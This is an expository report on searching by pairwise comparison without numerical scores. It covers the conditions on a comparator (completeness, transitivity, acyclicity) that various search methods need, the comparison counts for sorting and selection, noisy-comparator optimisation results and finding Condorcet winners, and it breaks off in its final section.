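# Searching by pairwise comparison without scores, and how consistent the comparisons must be

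## Comparisons, orderings and scores

Searching by pairwise comparison means looking for a good option by repeatedly comparing two candidates to see which is better, without measuring how good either one is. A judge who tastes two wines at a time searches this way, and so does a program that shows a person two drafts and keeps the one the person picks. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose, usually describe a searching agent as having one consistent ranking of all its options, or a number for each option, and taking whichever comes top. The two descriptions are compatible as long as the comparisons agree with one another, but when they don't, it is hard to say what the search is looking for.

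John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of optimisation and agents, gives a simple case in *Search in Territory vs Search in Map*. Someone has a pile of rocks, a reference weight and a balance scale, and wants to find the heaviest rock that does not outweigh the reference. The searcher compares each rock with the reference weight and discards it if it is heavier than the reference. If the rock passes, the searcher compares it with the best rock so far and keeps the heavier of the two as the new best. When the pile runs out, the best rock so far is the answer, and the searcher has found it without learning the mass of any rock.

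Wentworth contrasts this with weighing every rock on an ordinary scale, typing the masses into a spreadsheet and running the same procedure on the numbers. The spreadsheet is more useful if other questions about the rocks come up later, but it adds sources of error, since the scale may drift, the readings may be too coarse, or the searcher may match the winning row to the wrong rock. The balance method requires only that the balance work correctly.

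Wentworth remarks that comparing all pairs of *n* rocks in advance would take on the order of *n*² weighings, and a commenter on the essay replied that *n* log *n* would be enough to sort them. Once the scale has shown that A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, nobody has to weigh A against C. This shortcut requires "heavier than" to be transitive. It is transitive on a working balance because each rock has a mass and masses are numbers.

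The search for rocks has an objective, which is mass up to the limit that the reference sets, even though the search never uses a value for mass. If a person's taste or a committee's vote replaces the balance, there may be no quantity behind the verdicts. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026), a mathematical study of searching a space of points by comparison alone, assumes neither access to an objective function nor that one exists. Its target is a feasible point that the comparisons rank as most preferred. Its guarantee for the full search does, however, require the comparisons to be convex (roughly, the points at least as good as a given point form a region without dents or holes) and to meet further regularity conditions. The guarantee therefore depends on structure in the comparisons instead of in a function. The rest of this report examines how much of that structure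 a search needs, and for what purpose.

### The vocabulary of comparison

A comparator is anything that answers the question "which of these two options is better?", such as a person, a rule, a balance scale or a trained model. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) represents a comparator's answers as a questionnaire with one line for every pair of options and three boxes on each line: the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equally desirable. The questionnaire describes how the comparator would answer, even if nobody fills it in.

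Economists usually record these answers with a single relation, ≽, which means "at least as good as". A is strictly preferred to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The pair is tied if both hold and unranked if neither does.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference relation | All the verdicts a comparator would give, over every pair of options | Every reading the balance would show for two rocks from the pile |
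| Strict preference | The comparator ranks one option above the other | One tray sinks |
| Tie | The comparator ranks the two options as equally good | The trays stay level |
| Unranked pair | The comparator gives no ranking, not even a tie | A traveller cannot say whether a week in Rome or a sailing course would be better |
| Completeness | Every pair has a ranking, one way or as a tie | Price ranks any two cars in a showroom |
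| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C | If Ann is at least as tall as Bea, and Bea as Carl, then Ann is at least as tall as Carl |
| Cycle | A chain of strict preferences that returns to its start | Stone beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats stone |
| Maximal option | No available option beats it | Either of two rocks that tie for heaviest |
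| Condorcet winner | It beats every other available option in direct comparison | A rock heavier than each of the others |

Osborne and Rubinstein use "preference relation" only for verdicts that are both complete and transitive. The table uses the term more broadly, allowing comparators that are incomplete, intransitive or both. Osborne and Rubinstein also define a maximal option as one that is at least as good as every other. If the relation is complete, this is equivalent to being unbeaten. If some pairs are unranked, an option can be unbeaten without being maximal, because the comparator doesn't rank it against some other option. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is always the only maximal option, because it beats all the others.

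*Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on training machine-learning models with comparisons instead of ratings, suggests that a reviewer might find it easiest to answer with +1 or −1, or perhaps with +1, 0 or −1. The three-answer version has no separate option for "I cannot say". A reviewer who finds two options equally good and one who cannot rank them would presumably both enter 0, so the record would not distinguish a tie from an unranked pair.

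Completeness and transitivity are separate properties, as two ways of combining criteria show. Suppose a parent counts one holiday as at least as good as another only when all her children do. The resulting relation is transitive, but it leaves a pair unranked whenever two children disagree about it. Now suppose someone has three criteria without ties and chooses whichever option ranks higher on at least two of them. This rule ranks every pair, so it is complete, but it can produce a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

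Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. A drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she ranks each pair of neighbours as a tie. If ties were transitive, the first and last cups would also tie, but she can taste the difference between those two and prefers the first. Her rankings violate transitivity, yet they need not contain a cycle of strict preferences, because whenever she prefers one cup to another, it may always be the one with less sugar.

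### When an ordering can be turned into scores

A score gives each option X a number *u*(X) so that A ≽ B exactly when *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B). Economists call it an ordinal utility function. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so only a relation with both properties can have such a score. A cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A would require *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible. An unranked pair also rules out a score, because any two numbers can be compared.

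For a finite set of options the converse holds as well, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove it with a construction that anyone could carry out by hand:

1. Find the worst options, those that every option is at least as good as. A complete and transitive relation on a finite set always has at least one.
2. Give them the score 1 and remove them.
3. Find the worst of what remains, give those the score 2, and carry on until nothing is left.

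Options that leave at the same stage tie, and an option that leaves later beats every option that left earlier. Their example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A filmgoer wants above all to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. This is a lexicographic ordering, like alphabetical order. The first feature decides the comparison, and the next one is used only to break a tie. The construction gives 1 to the seat at the right-hand end of the front row and 2,000 to the seat at the left-hand end of the back row. The formula 50*r* − *c* + 1 gives the same numbers, where *r* is the row counted from the front and *c* is the column counted from the left.

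Only the order of those numbers is meaningful. Let *f* be any increasing function, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then *f*(*u*(A)) ≥ *f*(*u*(B)) exactly when *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B), so the transformed scores fit the comparisons just as well. For example, if *a* is the best of four options, *b* and *c* tie for second, and *d* is last, Osborne and Rubinstein score them 5, −1, −1 and −17, but 3, 2, 2 and 1 would fit equally well. The large gap between −1 and −17 does not mean that *d* is especially bad.

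According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most economists once treated preference as a by-product of pleasure and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should restrict themselves to ordinal comparisons. Economists then came to treat preference as the basic notion and utility as a number constructed to fit it. Similarly, if a search that only compares has a complete and transitive comparator and finitely many options, an observer can always construct a score that the search behaves as if it were maximising, whether or not the search contains one.

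On an infinite set, however, a complete and transitive ordering may have no real-valued score that fits it. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the standard example to the economist Gerard Debreu, who published it in 1954. Its options are the points of a square, each with two coordinates between 0 and 1, ranked by a simple rule called lexicographic order. The point with the larger first coordinate wins, and the second coordinate matters only when the first ones are equal.

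The proof is by contradiction. If a score *u* existed, then for every number *x* between 0 and 1, *u*(*x*, 1) would be larger than *u*(*x*, 0), because the point (*x*, 1) beats the point (*x*, 0). The gap between these two values would contain a fraction, as every gap between two real numbers does. If *a* is larger than *b*, then (*a*, 0) beats (*b*, 1), so the gap for *a* would lie entirely above the gap for *b* and the two could not share a fraction. Each *x* would therefore have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because one can list all the fractions in a sequence, but Georg Cantor showed that one cannot list all the real numbers between 0 and 1.

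The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry extends this failure to finite sets. That must be a mistake, since the cinema seats are also in lexicographic order and have a score. The result also applies only to scores that are real numbers. In a paper on non-Archimedean utility functions, whose values come from number systems in which some quantities are infinitely larger than others, Rizza obtains a large family of very simple scores for the lexicographic ordering of the plane. The comparisons on the plane are consistent, but it lacks a real-valued score because the real line has too little room for the ordering.

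Scores can sometimes represent a relation that is not transitive, though in a weaker sense. The coffee drinker's verdicts fit a score with a threshold, where she prefers one cup to another only when the difference in score is large enough for her to taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a more general result for finite sets, that a relation can be represented by scores and a threshold that may vary from pair to pair if and only if the relation has no cycles. Without cycles, then, there are scores that never contradict a strict preference, although they may differ for two options that the comparator does not separate.

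### What "needs a coherent ordering" can mean

People often say that a search needs a coherent ordering, meaning a complete and transitive one. This claim could be about at least four things, which require different amounts of consistency.

The consistency requirement could be about whether the search halts. With *n* rocks, the rock procedure stops after at most 2*n* − 1 weighings, even if the balance is broken and its readings are random. But a search that has no fixed list and moves on whenever it finds something better can go on forever if the comparisons form a cycle.

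The claim could also be that the search would otherwise fail to return an option that nothing beats. Returning one requires only that such an option exists and that the search finds it, which is a much weaker requirement than having every pair in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers A to each of the others. She has no reason to work out how B, C, D and E compare, because A would still be the right choice even if they were unranked or formed a cycle.

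Even a coherent ordering does not guarantee that the search will return the same option whatever order the options are compared in. If two rocks tie for heaviest, the searcher keeps whichever came out of the pile first, even though the balance is accurate. This does no harm, since the two rocks are equally good. It is more worrying when the comparisons contain a cycle, because different orders may then produce options that are not equally good.

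Finally, the claim could mean that other people could exploit an agent that acts on the results. In the standard example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she regards as an improvement. After three swaps she has stamp A again and thirty cents less. Even if this is a good argument against her preferences, it depends on repeated trades for money, so it gives no reason why one pass through a pile of rocks should require transitivity. Nor would a proof that some search always halts protect the collector from losing money.

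### Four plans and three criteria

A small example makes it possible to check all of this by hand. Someone has to choose among four plans, A, B, C and D, and has three criteria. If the plans were designs for a building, the criteria might be cost, sustainability and appearance. Each criterion ranks the plans from best to worst without ties:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
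| First | B | A | D | C |
| Second | A | D | C | B |
| Third | C | B | A | D |

The comparator follows the majority: one plan beats another if at least two of the three criteria rank it higher. This rule is convenient for an example and not obviously a wise way to choose a building. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, going by the majority treats every criterion as equally important, which is more natural when the rankings belong to different people than when they stand for things like sustainability and aesthetics. The six verdicts are:

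| Pair | Verdict | Criteria in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B beats A | First and third |
| B and C | C beats B | Second and third |
| C and D | D beats C | First and second |
| A and C | A beats C | First and second |
| B and D | B beats D | First and third |
| A and D | A beats D | All three |

Each criterion on its own is a complete and transitive ordering, so one could score the plans on it from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. The majority comparator is also complete and has no ties, but it is not transitive, because B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B. All four plans also form a cycle: B beats A, A beats D, D beats C, and C beats B.

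Every plan therefore loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner and no maximal option. No assignment of scores can reproduce the results of the comparisons.

D comes directly below A in all three rankings, as if it were plan A with a small defect. Without D, the other three plans form the usual Condorcet paradox. Nobody who accepts the three criteria has a reason to choose D while A is available. But D beats C, so a search that compares only one pair at a time may still end up with D.

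## How a search works when it can only compare

Suppose for now that the comparator is complete and transitive, so its comparisons are consistent with a single ranking of the options. The remaining questions are how many comparisons a search needs and how good an option it can find with them.

### Searching a list

Apart from the reference weight, the rock procedure is a single-pass scan, in which the searcher holds one option, compares each new one with it and keeps the winner. Scanning *n* options takes *n* − 1 comparisons.

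The winner may have been compared with very few of the other options. If the best of 1,000 options comes last, it wins the search with a single comparison. The searcher can still rely on the result because of transitivity. Each option the searcher held was at least as good as the one it replaced, back to the start of the list, so the last option ranks above 998 others that it was never compared with.

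If there are no ties, any method needs at least *n* − 1 comparisons to find the best of *n* options. Each comparison produces one loser, and any option that has not yet lost could still be the best, so the other *n* − 1 options must each lose at least once.

A knockout tournament pairs the options off, sends the winners into the next round and continues until one remains. Every match eliminates one option, so this also takes *n* − 1 comparisons. With enough judges, all the matches in a round can take place at the same time. A tournament of 1,000 options then takes ten rounds, whereas a scan has to make its 999 comparisons one after another.

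The tournament also makes it possible to find the second-best option with few extra comparisons. That option can only have lost to the champion, so it must be one of the champion's opponents. There are at most ten of these, so at most nine more comparisons will find it. In the example of the four plans, the first criterion ranks them B, A, D, C. If A meets B and C meets D, then B and D go through and B wins the final. The second-best plan must be A or D, and comparing the two gives A. After a scan, finding the second-best option can take many more comparisons. If the best option comes first in the list, it is compared with all the others, and the scan gives no information about how they rank among themselves.

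Sorting puts the whole list in order, which requires more comparisons. Without ties, *n* options have *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can produce at most 2^*k* different sequences of outcomes. Sorting correctly requires a different sequence for every order, so 2^*k* must be at least *n*!, and *k* at least log₂(*n*!). For 1,000 options, *k* must be at least 8,530.

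Binary insertion gets close to that minimum. The searcher keeps a sorted list and compares each new option with the middle item, then with the middle of the half where the option belongs, and so on until its place is clear. Inserting the thousandth option takes at most ten comparisons, and sorting all thousand takes at most 8,977.

| Task | Comparisons for *n* options | For 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|
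| Find the best, by scan or knockout | *n* − 1 | 999 |
| Find the best two, by knockout | At most *n* + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − 2 | 1,008 |
| Rank everything, by any method | At least log₂(*n*!) in the worst case | 8,530 |
| Rank everything, by binary insertion | At most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ − 2^⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 | 8,977 |
| Compare every pair | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 499,500 |

Comparing every pair amounts to answering every question in Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire. A scan of 1,000 options covers only one question in 500 and relies on transitivity for the rest, so it can go wrong when the comparator is not transitive.

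### When the comparator makes mistakes

Real comparators make errors. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) analyses a simple case, in which the comparator gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability below one half, independently each time. The obvious remedy is to repeat each comparison several times and take the majority answer.

The number of times each comparison must be repeated depends on how much better than a coin toss the comparator is. If it is right with probability ½ + *ν*, then by Hoeffding's inequality the majority of *m* answers is wrong with probability at most *e*^(−2*ν*²*m*). A scan of 1,000 options involves 999 comparisons, so to keep the chance of any mistake below 1%, each majority vote should be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 times. If the comparator errs 10% of the time, 37 answers per pair are enough, or about 37,000 in total. If it errs 45% of the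 time, the same guarantee takes 2,303 answers per pair, or 2.3 million in total.

The number of repetitions grows with 1/*ν*², so halving the advantage quadruples the repetitions needed. The number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, because the failure probability falls exponentially with each added vote. The searcher does not have to know *ν* beforehand. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* cites an adaptive rule that repeats a comparison until the answer is clear enough, which takes a number of repetitions of the same order.

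Majority voting uses more comparisons than necessary. Repeating each comparison about log *n* times raises a sort's total from the order of *n* log *n* to the order of *n* log² *n*. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* removes the extra logarithmic factor by building the sort from binary searches that tolerate errors. As the error rate goes to zero, its bounds approach those of ordinary sorting.

All this depends on the errors being independent. If a taster picks the worse of two wines every time, asking again won't help. *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (2015) considers a comparator that is reliable when two options differ by more than some threshold and may give any answer when they are closer. A scan with such a comparator can end far from the best option, since each newcomer may be slightly worse than the option it replaces. The paper's method finds an option within two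 thresholds of the best of *n* options using 2*n*^(3/2) comparisons. For 1,000 options that is about 63,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 499,500 for the same guarantee.

### Searching a space too large to list

There are too many ways to design a bridge or bake a cake to check them all. Local search starts from one option and keeps moving to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. A baker searches this way by making small changes to the sugar, butter or baking time and keeping each change that improves the cake. If there are finitely many options and the comparator is transitive, the search must halt, because each new option is better than all the earlier ones and so the search never returns to them. But it may halt at a recipe that no small change improves, even though a very different recipe would be much better.

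In a continuous space, a point has infinitely many neighbours, so the method has to choose which to try. The stochastic three-point method picks a random direction, compares the current point with the points one step forwards and one step backwards along it, and keeps the best of the three. This takes two comparisons.

The Nelder–Mead method, a classic that practitioners still use widely, holds several points at once. In a space of *d* dimensions it keeps *d* + 1 of them, so in a plane they form a triangle. One round goes as follows:

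1. Rank the points from best to worst.
2. Reflect the worst point through the centre of the others, which gives a trial point on the far side.
3. If the trial point beats all the current points, try going further in the same direction and keep the better of the two trials.
4. If it beats the second-worst point but not the best, put it in place of the worst.
5. Otherwise try a point closer to the centre. If that fails too, shrink the whole figure towards its best point.

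Nelder–Mead makes every decision by comparison, so it never needs a value, but its theory is weak. Optimisers usually minimise, so from here on a lower value of a function *f* is better. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* recounts that people believed for a time that the method always found the minimum of a convex function, which is roughly one shaped like a bowl. McKinnon then constructed a smooth counterexample in two variables, *f*(*x*, *y*) = 6*x*² + *y* + *y*² for positive *x* and 360*x*² + *y* + *y*² for negative *x*. Its minimum is at (0, −½), but from a suitable starting triangle, Nelder–Mead shrinks towards (0, 0), where the function still slopes.

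Rank-based evolution strategies work with a larger group of points and use only their ranks to guide the search. They scatter perhaps 20 trial points around a centre, rank them, average the best five to get a new centre, and scatter again. They also widen or narrow the scatter according to what has worked.

### Why increasing transformations make no difference

A method that uses only comparisons behaves identically on a function *f* and on any increasing transformation of it, such as its cube or its exponential. The transformation changes the function's values but not their order, so every comparison has the same result.

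If the method runs on both functions from the same start and with the same random numbers, the first pair it compares is the same in both runs, and so is the first answer. The second pair depends only on the start, the random numbers and the first answer, so it is also the same. The same reasoning applies to every later comparison.

Conversely, if two functions produce the same comparisons everywhere, each is an increasing transformation of the other. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* illustrates this with three functions on the plane, on which a search by comparison takes the same path. The first is the distance from the origin, which is convex. The second is the logarithm of one plus that distance, which is not convex. The third equals that logarithm up to distance 1 and then jumps to the distance itself, so it is not continuous.

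Methods that use values can behave very differently on two functions that produce the same comparisons. Newton's method uses the slope and curvature of *f* to estimate where the minimum is, then moves there. On *x*² it reaches the minimum in one step. On √|*x*|, which has the same minimum and orders points the same way, each step moves the search from *x* to 3*x*, tripling its distance from the minimum.

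*Comparison-Based Algorithms are Robust and Randomized Algorithms are Anytime* (Gelly, Ruette and Teytaud, 2007) defines comparison-based methods by this invariance. Some evolutionary methods lack it because they use fitness-proportional selection, in which a candidate's chance of being copied is proportional to its score. Two candidates with scores of 1 and 3 have chances of 25% and 75%. Adding 100 to both scores keeps their ranking the same but makes their chances almost equal.

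They also prove that comparisons can be as good as values in the worst case. The result applies to any family of functions that contains every increasing transformation of each of its members. If a deterministic method that can use the values gets within a distance *ε* of the minimum after *N* evaluations for every function in the family, then a method that uses only comparisons can do the same with the same *ε* and *N*.

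The proof runs the original method on invented values. The first point gets the value 0. A later point that ranks between two earlier ones gets a value halfway between theirs. A point that ranks above or below all the earlier ones gets a value slightly beyond the most extreme so far, and a point that ties with an earlier one gets the same value. The invented values are in the right order, so some increasing transformation of *f* takes exactly these values at these points. That transformation belongs to the family, so the original guarantee covers the run. The numbers in such a search only record the ranking so far.

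The theorem is about the worst case over a very broad family of functions, where values are useless because any set of values in the right order could occur. People often know more about their problem. If they know that *f* is quadratic, they should use the values, since Newton's method would then finish in one step.

### What a search loses without magnitudes

A search that can only compare points cannot use the sufficient-decrease test, which makes other methods reliable. Direct search, for example, tries steps of a fixed length *α* in several directions and halves *α* if none works. The versions with good guarantees accept a step only if it lowers *f* by enough, typically at least *cα*² for some constant *c*.

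Each accepted step of length *α* lowers *f* by at least *cα*², so if *f* can fall by at most Δ in total, the search can accept at most Δ/(*cα*²) such steps before it has to shorten them. It shortens them only when no direction gives a sufficient decrease, which for a smooth function means the slope is at most a fixed multiple of *α*. As *α* shrinks, the search must therefore reach a point where the slope is nearly zero, within a number of steps that can be calculated in advance.

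A comparison can show that *f* has fallen, but not by how much. A search that accepts every improvement may therefore make a very long series of tiny ones at the same step length, and the counting argument no longer limits how many. Purely comparison-based versions of direct search exist, but according to *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, their worst-case guarantees allow an exponential number of steps.

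Searching by comparison is also slow when the searcher wants high precision. Ignoring ties, each comparison gives a single yes or no. Locating a point in *d* dimensions to one part in 1,000 along each axis means picking out one of 1,000^*d* small cells, which takes at least *d* log₂ 1,000, or about 10*d*, comparisons. Every further decimal digit takes at least another 3.3*d*. Newton's method, by contrast, roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step when it is close to a well-behaved minimum. Gelly and colleagues cite a matching result that a comparison-based method can at best reduce its distance from the optimum by a constant factor per comparison, and that this factor gets closer to 1 as *d* grows.

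Without knowing how much better one candidate is than another, a searcher cannot tell whether the likely gain from examining one more is worth the effort, which makes it harder to decide when to stop.

### Guarantees from noisy comparisons

Despite these losses, a search by comparison can have a guarantee if the problem has enough structure. Much of the current theory goes back to the 2012 paper *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, in which Jamieson, Nowak and Recht studied searches that get information only from comparisons. They had in mind tasks such as fitting glasses or a hearing aid, where the patient can say whether one setting is better or worse than another but cannot give a meaningful score.

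Their comparator can make mistakes, and it may make more of them when two options are close. It gives the right answer about *x* and *y* with probability at least

½ + min{*δ*₀, *μ*|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)|^(*κ*−1)},

where *δ*₀, *μ* and *κ* are constants. If *κ* is 1, the comparator has a fixed advantage over guessing for every pair. If *κ* is larger, the advantage vanishes as the two values approach each other. Comparing two measurements with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise gives *κ* = 2, which corresponds to a popular model of how people make comparative judgements.

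The method picks one coordinate at random and searches along it for the lowest point. If *f* falls and then rises along that line, comparing two trial points narrows the search. When the left point is better, the minimum cannot lie beyond the right one, so the method can discard that end. With well-chosen points, each new comparison leaves about 62% of the interval, and ten leave less than 1%. To cope with errors, the method repeats each comparison until the result is clear enough.

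For strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some parabola, Jamieson and colleagues show that with *κ* = 2 the error after *T* comparisons falls roughly as 1/√*T*. The error is the gap in *f* between the point found and the minimum. They also prove that no method using noisy values of *f* can beat this rate in their setting. Comparisons therefore match values in how fast the error falls with *T*, although the guarantee for comparisons gets worse faster as the number of dimensions grows. Both are slower than noisy measurements of the slope, which give an error of order 1/*T*.

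Cauwet and Teytaud (2016), in *Noisy Optimization*, nevertheless reach 1/*T* with comparisons alone on quadratic functions. Their method uses noise to infer magnitudes. Suppose *f*(*x*) = (*x* − *x**)², where *x** is an unknown minimum between −1 and 1, and each reading of *f* has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The searcher compares the points 1 and −1 many times. If *x** is 0, each point gives the lower reading half the time. If *x** is 0.25, the point 1 gives the lower reading about 76% of the time, so a searcher who observes that frequency can infer *x**.

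This doesn't contradict the 2012 bound, because the hard cases in that proof confine the search to a region that shrinks as *T* grows. Cauwet and Teytaud keep comparing points that are far apart, even when they have a good estimate of the minimum. Their method also requires knowing the form of the noise. In their experiments with much weaker noise, it stopped improving near the optimum. When one point wins every time, the searcher can't tell how much better it is.

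Both results assume a single valley. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and aims for a point where the slope is at most *ε*, which need not be the best point overall. The method is a simple local search that steps in a random direction, makes one noisy comparison, and keeps the new point if the comparison favours it.

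If the comparator has a fixed advantage *ν*, this takes on the order of *k*/(*ν*²*ε*²) comparisons, where *k* is the number of directions that affect *f*. This number may be far smaller than the number of dimensions. The parts of a random step that lie in the other directions do not change *f*, so they do not affect the comparison. The method therefore needs fewer comparisons when *k* is small, even if no one has identified the *k* directions.

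A fixed advantage is a generous assumption, because neighbouring points become nearly equal and harder to tell apart as the search reaches flatter regions. The paper therefore also considers a comparator that returns a number between −1 and 1. The sign indicates the winner and the size indicates confidence. When the advantage shrinks in proportion to the gap in value, the method combines many such answers at each step and needs on the order of *k*²/*ε*⁴ comparisons. Halving *ε* then multiplies the number of comparisons by 16 instead of 4. This comparator also gives more information than a plain judgement of better or worse, since its confidence carries some information about the size of the gap.

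### Optimisation without an objective function

In all these results, the comparisons give imperfect information about a function. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, by Katya Scheinberg and Zikai Xiong, assumes no underlying function and uses only an error-free comparator.

Because the search has no values, Scheinberg and Xiong measure progress by the distance between the optimal points and the level set of a point *x*. The level set consists of all the points that tie with *x*, like the contour line through a place on a map. If the distance is small, *x* ties with some point close to an optimum, even if *x* itself is far away.

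The level set also gives the direction of improvement, because it separates the points better than *x* from the worse ones. The direction *w* points straight across the level set to the worse side, so the search should go the opposite way. To find *w*, the searcher picks a direction *u*, takes a small step of length *h*, and compares the new point *x* + *hu* with *x*. If the level set were flat, the new point would be worse when *u* is less than 90° from *w* and better when it is more than 90° away, so each answer would eliminate half of the possible directions.

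Level sets usually curve, so the answer has a margin of error. Scheinberg and Xiong assume that two balls of some radius *r* can touch at *x*, one containing only points at least as good as *x* and the other lying on the worse side. The better ball is centred at *x* − *rw*, and the squared distance from there to the new point is *h*² + *r*² + 2*hr* cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between *u* and *w*. If cos *θ* is below −*h*/(2*r*), this is less than *r*², so the new point lies inside the better ball and must beat *x*. So if the new point doesn't beat *x*, cos *θ* is at least −*h*/(2*r*). Likewise, the other ball shows that if the new point is at least as good as *x*, cos *θ* is at most *h*/(2*r*). Shorter steps and flatter level sets make the margin smaller.

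The method then looks for directions along the level set, in which the options get neither better nor worse. In a given plane, it starts with two directions at right angles, one leading to a better point and one to a worse point. It repeatedly tests the direction halfway between them and keeps the half of the angle where the answer changes. Doing this in *d* − 1 suitable planes gives *d* − 1 directions along the level set, all at right angles to one another. Only one line is at right angles to all of them, and a final comparison shows in which direction along it the options get worse.

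Finding the direction *w* in *d* dimensions to within an error of *ε* takes on the order of *d* log(*d*/*ε*) comparisons. In ten dimensions, the paper's formula gives at most 127 comparisons for an error of 0.01. No method can do much better, because each answer may rule out no more than half of the remaining directions, so any method needs at least on the order of *d* log(1/*ε*) comparisons.

The search repeatedly estimates *w* and takes a step in the opposite direction. It compares each new point with the best so far and keeps the better one. If the search starts at distance *D* from the nearest optimal point and the directions are exact, then after *K* steps of length *D*/√*K*, the level set of the best point found is at most *D*/√*K* from the optimal points.

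Getting this distance down to *ε* therefore takes about *D*²/*ε*² steps. Each step needs a new estimate of *w*, so the total is on the order of *dD*²/*ε*² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper proves that no method can take fewer steps in general if it moves only along combinations of the directions it has found, apart from corrections to stay within the permitted set.

Cutting-plane methods need fewer comparisons when *ε* is very small. With convex comparisons, each estimate of *w* rules out a half of the space, and these methods keep track of the region that remains. They need on the order of *d*² log(*dR*/*ε*) comparisons, where *R* is the width of the initial region. However, storing and updating a description of the remaining region takes a lot of memory and computation in high dimensions.

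The guarantee for the step-by-step method requires a convex function whose level sets do not become sharply curved too far from the optimum. McKinnon's function meets these conditions, so the step-by-step method can get arbitrarily close to its minimum using only comparisons. Nelder–Mead's failure on this function is therefore due to a defect in Nelder–Mead itself.

The guarantee also assumes that the comparator never errs, which is harder to defend in practice. Precise directions require a very short step *h*, but a short step makes the two options nearly equal, and people find such pairs hardest to compare. Repeating the question helps if the comparator beats guessing by a fixed margin. Scheinberg and Xiong exclude comparators whose margin depends on the gap in value from their framework, because describing such a comparator already requires a function.

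They also assume that the comparisons are complete and transitive. Transitivity makes the sets of better points nest: if *y* is at least as good as *x*, then every point at least as good as *y* is also at least as good as *x*. The best point so far is therefore at least as close to optimal, by their measure, as any other point on the path.

The guarantee also assumes that the points tied with *x* make up the whole boundary of the set of points at least as good as *x*. This rules out the lexicographic ordering of the square, where that boundary is a vertical line but each point ties only with itself. A theorem of Debreu's implies that any complete and transitive ordering that meets this condition can be represented by a real-valued score. The guarantee therefore covers only comparators for which such a score exists, even though the search never uses it.

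## How much consistency a search needs

The guarantees so far assume a complete and transitive comparator, but many searches work under weaker conditions. The table lists four conditions, from least to most demanding, and what each is enough for.

| Condition | What follows |
|---|---|
| One option beats all the others | Every scan and every knockout returns it |
| No cycles | Every finite set has a maximal option, and local search on a finite set halts |
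| Transitive strict preference | Every single-pass scan returns a maximal option |
| Completeness and transitivity | Any two options that a scan might return, in different orders, are interchangeable |

The first condition, unlike the others, concerns one particular set of options. If two rocks tie for heaviest, the pile has no Condorcet winner, even though the balance is perfectly consistent.

The other three conditions differ only when the comparator leaves some pairs tied or unranked. Suppose it always picks a winner, and it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. It must then prefer either *x* to *z* or *z* to *x*, but preferring *z* to *x* would complete a cycle. So a comparator that always picks a winner and has no cycles is transitive.

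### One option that beats all the others

If there is a Condorcet winner, every scan returns it, because it displaces whatever option the searcher is holding and no later option can displace it. A knockout also returns it, because it wins every match it plays. The verdicts between the other options don't affect the result. Suppose a fifth plan, E, joins plans A, B, C and D and ranks first on two of the three criteria. The original four still beat one another in a cycle, but a search through all five returns E regardless of the order in which they are compared.

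The searcher may not know whether a Condorcet winner exists. A scan always returns an option, but the searcher can't tell from the result whether it is a Condorcet winner or part of a cycle and happened to come up at the right moment.

One way to check for a Condorcet winner is to run a knockout, with any byes in the first round, and then compare the champion with every option it has not met. With 1,000 options, 24 sit out the first round and the other 976 play, which leaves 512, and nine more rounds produce a champion. The champion has won at least nine matches, so at most 990 options remain to compare it with. If it beats them all, it is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise there is none, because every other option has already failed to win a match.

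The total is at most 999 + 990 = 1,989 comparisons, or 2*n* − ⌊log₂ *n*⌋ − 2 for *n* options. Dey's *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) credits this bound to Balasubramanian and colleagues (1997) and notes that Procaccia later rediscovered it. If the comparator always names a winner, no method can guarantee an answer with fewer comparisons. Scanning the list and then checking the winner can take slightly more, 1,997 comparisons, because a winner that comes last in the list has met only one opponent.

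So certainty takes about twice as many comparisons as the search itself. Dey's example is a choice among drugs, where finding out which of two works better may take a clinical trial. The check might be unnecessary in that case, because Dey ranks the drugs by their probability of curing the disease, and probabilities are numbers, so accurate comparisons would be transitive.

### No cycles

If the comparator has no cycles, every finite set contains a maximal option, meaning one that no other option in the set beats. A search can find one by starting at any option and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current option. It can never return to an option it has left, so it must eventually stop at a maximal one. Conversely, if there is a cycle, the options in it form a set without a maximal option. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* credits this equivalence to the economist Amartya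 Sen.

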